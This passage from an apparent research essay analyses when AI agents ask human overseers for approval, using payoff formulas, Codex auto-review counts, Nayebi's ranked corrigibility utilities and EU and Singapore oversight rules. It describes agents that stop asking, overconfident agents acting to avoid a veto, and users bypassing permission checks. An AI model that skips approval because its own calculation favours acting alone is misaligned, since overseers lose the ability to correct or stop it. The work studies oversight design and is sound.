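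The study can't show whether these were the right moments to stop. That would require comparing similar tasks with and without the question, for instance by withholding some questions at random. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that choose between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. It concludes that accuracy on recorded examples of when to step in doesn't predict how much an agent will benefit users, and calls for evidence about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

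People seem to respond more strongly to the burden of approvals than the quiz models did. According to Anthropic's later report on its automated check, by mid-2026 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the product not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The earlier figures on experience date from before that check became the default, so those users had to turn off manual approval themselves.

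OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, show why approving every step is becoming harder. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimate that 25.6% of individual users in May 2026 gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, up from 2.1% in December 2025. On a single day in June, the median OpenAI employee using Codex ran it for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% ran about 71 agent-hours or more a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

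Johnston and colleagues measured how much work people delegate, but their main results do not include rates of approval, pausing or interruption. Their measure of running time also leaves out gaps of more than 30 minutes. Many of these gaps are agents waiting for a person, and such long delays would give an agent the most reason to stop asking.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

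In this system, fixed boundaries and a separate reviewer determine when a person is asked, so the counts don't show how the working agent would weigh the query cost. They do show how rarely an answer might matter. Suppose the seven refusals were all correct and the reviewer missed nothing. At the network example's query cost of 0.6, asking a perfect overseer about all 720 actions would lose 432. If each of the seven bad actions would lose 50, the overseer would prevent a loss of 350. Asking about every action would be worthwhile only if a bad action lost more than about 62 on average.

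## Conditions under which an agent keeps asking

The earlier sections set a minimum accuracy for the engineer and a maximum response time, each with the other held fixed. In practice the two limits depend on each other, because a better answer is worth a longer wait. With a query cost of 0.6 and a waiting cost of 0.5 an hour, the network agent should ask only if

**mean response time < (14q − 9.6)/0.5 hours**

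The limit on waiting is 24 minutes for an engineer who is right 70% of the time, 6 hours if she is right 90% of the time, and 8.8 hours if she is always right. Below 68.6%, she isn't worth asking even if she answers instantly. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the limit by about 17 minutes.

An agent can use the same formula to choose whom to ask. A junior engineer who is right 80% of the time and answers in half an hour adds a net 1.35 to the agent's payoff. A senior engineer who is right 95% of the time is the better choice if she answers within 4.7 hours on average.

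For other payoffs and beliefs, the condition is

**mean response time < [(G + L) × q − max(G, L) − c] / w**

where G is the expected gain the agent misses by never acting (9 here) and L is the expected loss from always acting (5 here). As before, it assumes that the engineer is equally accurate on good and bad fixes, that every hour of waiting costs the same, and that the chance to act doesn't expire.

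### Larger losses and more confident agents

The table gives the longest mean response time, in hours, at which the agent still asks. A good fix always gains 10.

| Agent's confidence and loss from a bad fix | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure, loses 50 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 90% sure, loses 20 | never asks | never asks | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% sure, loses 80 | 4.6 | 8 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
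| 95% sure, loses 50 | never asks | never asks | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 98% sure, loses 50 | never asks | never asks | never asks | 0.8 |
| 99% sure, loses 50 | never asks | never asks | never asks | never asks |
| 99% sure, loses 500 | never asks | 2.8 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

A larger possible loss makes the agent willing to wait longer, but only up to a loss of 90. Above that, an agent that is 90% sure would leave the fault alone if it couldn't ask, and the engineer's mistaken approvals do more damage. When the engineer's accuracy is 0.9, the longest wait the agent accepts peaks at 13.2 hours, then falls to 11 hours at a loss of 200. If the engineer takes too long, an agent facing a loss above 90 does nothing, so its unwillingness to wait is less of a risk for the overseer.

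Confidence has a much stronger effect. Raising the agent's confidence from 90% to 95% cuts the limit from 6 hours to 1.4 for an engineer who is right 90% of the time. The last row shows that if the agent's error rate falls tenfold but its mistakes become ten times as expensive, the limits hardly move. A company that gives better agents more dangerous work can therefore expect them to wait about as long for approval as before. If it keeps them on the same work, it should expect them to stop asking.

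### What would make the agent ask again

Suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time and takes five hours on average to answer. At that accuracy, asking her is better than acting only if her average delay is under 3.2 hours. At five hours, asking is worth 0.9 less than acting. A designer could change any of five things.

| Change | What it would take for the agent to ask her |
|---|---|
| Cheaper questions | Not enough alone: the limit is 4.4 hours even if questions are free |
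| Faster responses | A mean response time under 3.2 hours |
| A better-informed engineer | An accuracy above 86.4% |
| Safe work to do meanwhile | A waiting cost below 0.32 an hour |
| A penalty for acting without approval | A penalty above 0.9 |

Cutting the query cost by 0.1 adds only 12 minutes to the longest wait an agent will accept. The query cost matters more for confident agents. An agent that is 99% sure never asks at a query cost of 0.6, but at 0.1 it would wait up to 48 minutes for a perfect answer.

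An agent can get a faster response by paging two engineers and following whichever answers first. If each is equally likely to answer at any moment, this halves the mean wait to 2.5 hours but doubles the query cost, and asking is still 0.25 worse than acting. If the query cost per page is also halved, asking is 0.35 better than acting. A quick acknowledgement also makes the agent more willing to wait, because it confirms that the page arrived.

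The agent can improve the engineer's accuracy by sending her the proposed change and the test results. Raising her accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 2.8 hours to the limit. But the extra material takes time to read, so it has to add a percentage point of accuracy for every 17 minutes of delay. As the research on AI advice showed, an assessment from the agent can also lead her to investigate less.

Safe work lowers the waiting cost, and halving that cost doubles the limit at every accuracy. Lowering it doesn't help if the answer is worth less than the query cost, because the agent wouldn't ask even with no waiting cost.

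A penalty makes acting alone less attractive but doesn't change the value of asking. Each unit of penalty adds two hours to the limit until the penalty reaches 4. Above 4, the agent would rather leave the fault alone than act without approval. It then asks this engineer only if she takes less than 11.2 hours on average, and otherwise drops the fix, however large the penalty. A penalty can also make the agent ask when both sides would be better off if it didn't, and the resulting loss on each fix can be nearly as large as the penalty.

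### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The overconfident agent described earlier is 99.9% sure of fixes that succeed 90% of the time. The engineer is right 90% of the time and answers in an hour, so asking her would add 2.5 per fix, but the agent calculates that it would lose 2.05.

The first four changes in the table barely affect this agent, because it values a perfect answer at only 0.05. Even if questions were free and instant, it would ignore anyone who was right less than 99.5% of the time.

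A penalty above 2.05 makes the agent ask. For a well-calibrated agent, the same penalty would raise the limit from 6 hours to about 10, causing some unnecessary waiting. The agent also has to expect the penalty, so if the company detects only half of all unapproved actions, the penalty has to be twice as large. If the agent is wrong about the goal, like the faulty agent in Carey's game, the penalty has to exceed whatever the agent mistakenly expects to gain by avoiding a veto.

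The agent may also underestimate the engineer, and once it has stopped asking, it won't find out if she has improved. Telling it that she has may not be enough, since the language models in the quiz by You and colleagues barely reacted to an expert's stated accuracy. Requiring the agent to ask about a random sample of fixes would give it first-hand evidence of her accuracy and its own success rate.

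### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can also try to stop the agent from making this trade at all. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate utilities and ranks them:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores +1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points for changing the chance that she can shut it down, compared with doing nothing.
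3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing the prospects of a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **The task.** This is the ordinary payoff, which has to stay between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights, α₁ to α₅, get smaller down the list and satisfy

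**α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅**

**α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅**

**α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|**

where |c| is the smallest low-impact penalty above zero. In the network example, B is 50. If |c| is 1, the weights 204, 203, 102, 101 and 1 are large enough. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 408 on deference. The most it could lose by waiting is 204 on truthfulness, 101 on impact and 100 on the task, or 405 in total. So it waits, whatever it believes about the fix or the engineer.

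Nayebi's single-round theorem rests on this comparison. Any policy that sometimes acts without waiting for the human would score higher if it waited instead. The same argument then rules out lying, and then unnecessary impact. The best policy therefore always waits, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact low. It pursues the task only within those limits. This holds no matter how often the human makes mistakes. It also holds no matter what the human and the agent each know, unlike in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game.

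The ranking effectively imposes a penalty for unapproved action that no task payoff can outweigh. The penalty also applies to switching off, so the agent can't avoid it by dropping the fix. Its size doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so overconfidence about the fix no longer stops the agent from asking.

The drawback is that the agent asks even when asking is a bad idea. Nayebi's game has no penalty for waiting, and counting one as part of the task payoff couldn't change the agent's decision. The ranked agent would wait two days for an engineer who is right 90% of the time, and so lose 21 on every fix compared with acting at once. It would also ask an engineer whose answers were no better than a coin toss. Making questions less burdensome and answers faster or better would still improve the results, but people would have to notice when this was needed, because the agent would keep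 asking even if its overseer became too slow.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Real agents would have to learn these utilities, and they would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves that in a single round the chance of a failure (acting without approval, lying or having avoidable impact) is at most

**(planning error + 4 × largest error in the learned total) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)**

Each Δ is the margin by which the weights meet one of the three conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. If the learned deference score is off by 0.01 somewhere on its scale from −1 to 1, the weight of 204 turns this into an error of 2.04, and the bound comes to 13.6. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the error by ten. The theorem is reassuring only if the agent learns deference very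 precisely, including in situations its training didn't cover.

The multi-round theorem also covers agents that create other agents, which inherit the same ranked utilities. It requires much larger margins because breaking a rule now might bring higher scores later. Each margin must exceed the most that all later rounds could add, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in one round, where γ is the discount factor. Raising a weight widens its margin but also raises that largest score. Nayebi calculates that raising the weights works only if γ is below 1/2 for the first two margins and below a limit of at most 1/3 for the third.

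Those figures treat each margin separately. The ranking also requires the first three weights to be larger than the fourth. For all the conditions to hold together, the discount factor γ must be below 1/11, which means the next round counts for less than a tenth as much as the present one. The experiments in *The Oversight Game* used a discount factor of 0.99. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards when the discount factor is higher, but doesn't work out how a cap would change the margins.

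The multi-round bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. When γ is 1/11, three rounds multiply the error term by 133. If the agent learns and plans perfectly and the margins are large enough, the chance of failure is zero. Another result uses a "control meter", which measures how much control people have lost on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for an agent that breaks no rule, the bound over ten rounds allows a 98.8% chance that the meter passes 0.5.

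An agent that always defers can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and gets approval, but the result is worse than if it had stopped. To show that the agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops any action that looks worse than stopping, given what she knows. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that this assumption is demanding. The multi-round version of the benefit result is weaker still, because it applies only if the worst round is expected to go as well as the best possible round.

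Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version. In the version for a January 2026 workshop, Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and presents them as a guide to what developers should learn to measure. Both versions consider an attacker who overwrites the agent's utilities. No method can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever break the rules, but an auditor can efficiently test whether an agent does so within a fixed number of steps.

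### What rules require

European law requires less than Nayebi's ranking does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Many agents fall outside the article because it covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

The requirement will not apply to the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared.

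Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These duties don't set a response time or a level of accuracy, or require approval before each action. An agent that acts first and lets its overseer reverse the action might well comply.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also find, in *Regulating AI Agents*, that the Act requires providers to build in oversight measures or specify them, but doesn't clearly oblige the organisations that use a system to put complex measures into practice. Those organisations must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. That should help accuracy, but an organisation would seem to meet this requirement even if its well-trained engineer took two days to answer.

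Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that may be infeasible for agents. People would have to follow an agent's actions in real time, but agents can work in groups and at superhuman speed and scale. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Even where oversight is possible, its cost can cancel out the benefit of an autonomous agent.

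The condition at the start of this section supports their point about speed. If each second of delay meant a loss of 1, an engineer who is right 90% of the time would have three seconds to answer, which is too short to read a network change. This is an argument against approving urgent actions one at a time, but a weaker one against limits that people set in advance. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions, only 720 went beyond what the agent could do without permission. An operator can slow an agent down at those points and let it run at full speed elsewhere.

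Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, takes this approach in its guidance on agents. It asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. The four triggers it lists are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The agent puts deference first in these cases, as in Nayebi's ranking, and can weigh the costs in others.

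Requiring approval only at checkpoints loses much less value than always requiring it. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time but takes 12 hours, so asking is worth 1 per fix and acting is worth 4. Over a hundred fixes, always asking yields 100 and never asking yields 400. If checkpoints cover ten of the hundred, the total is 370. The operator gives up 30 and gets a human decision on the ten fixes where overconfidence would do the most damage. The operator chooses the checkpoints in advance, based largely on what an action could destroy, so they don't depend on how sure the agent is.

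Some policy proposals would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This agrees with the condition, in which a more reliable agent has less reason to ask, but it bases the decision on the agent's record instead of its own confidence. About 250 successful fixes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1.2%. Below that rate, even a perfect, instant answer isn't worth the query cost of 0.6. But the record is evidence only about similar fixes, so 250 routine repairs would show little about how the agent handles a deliberate exception.
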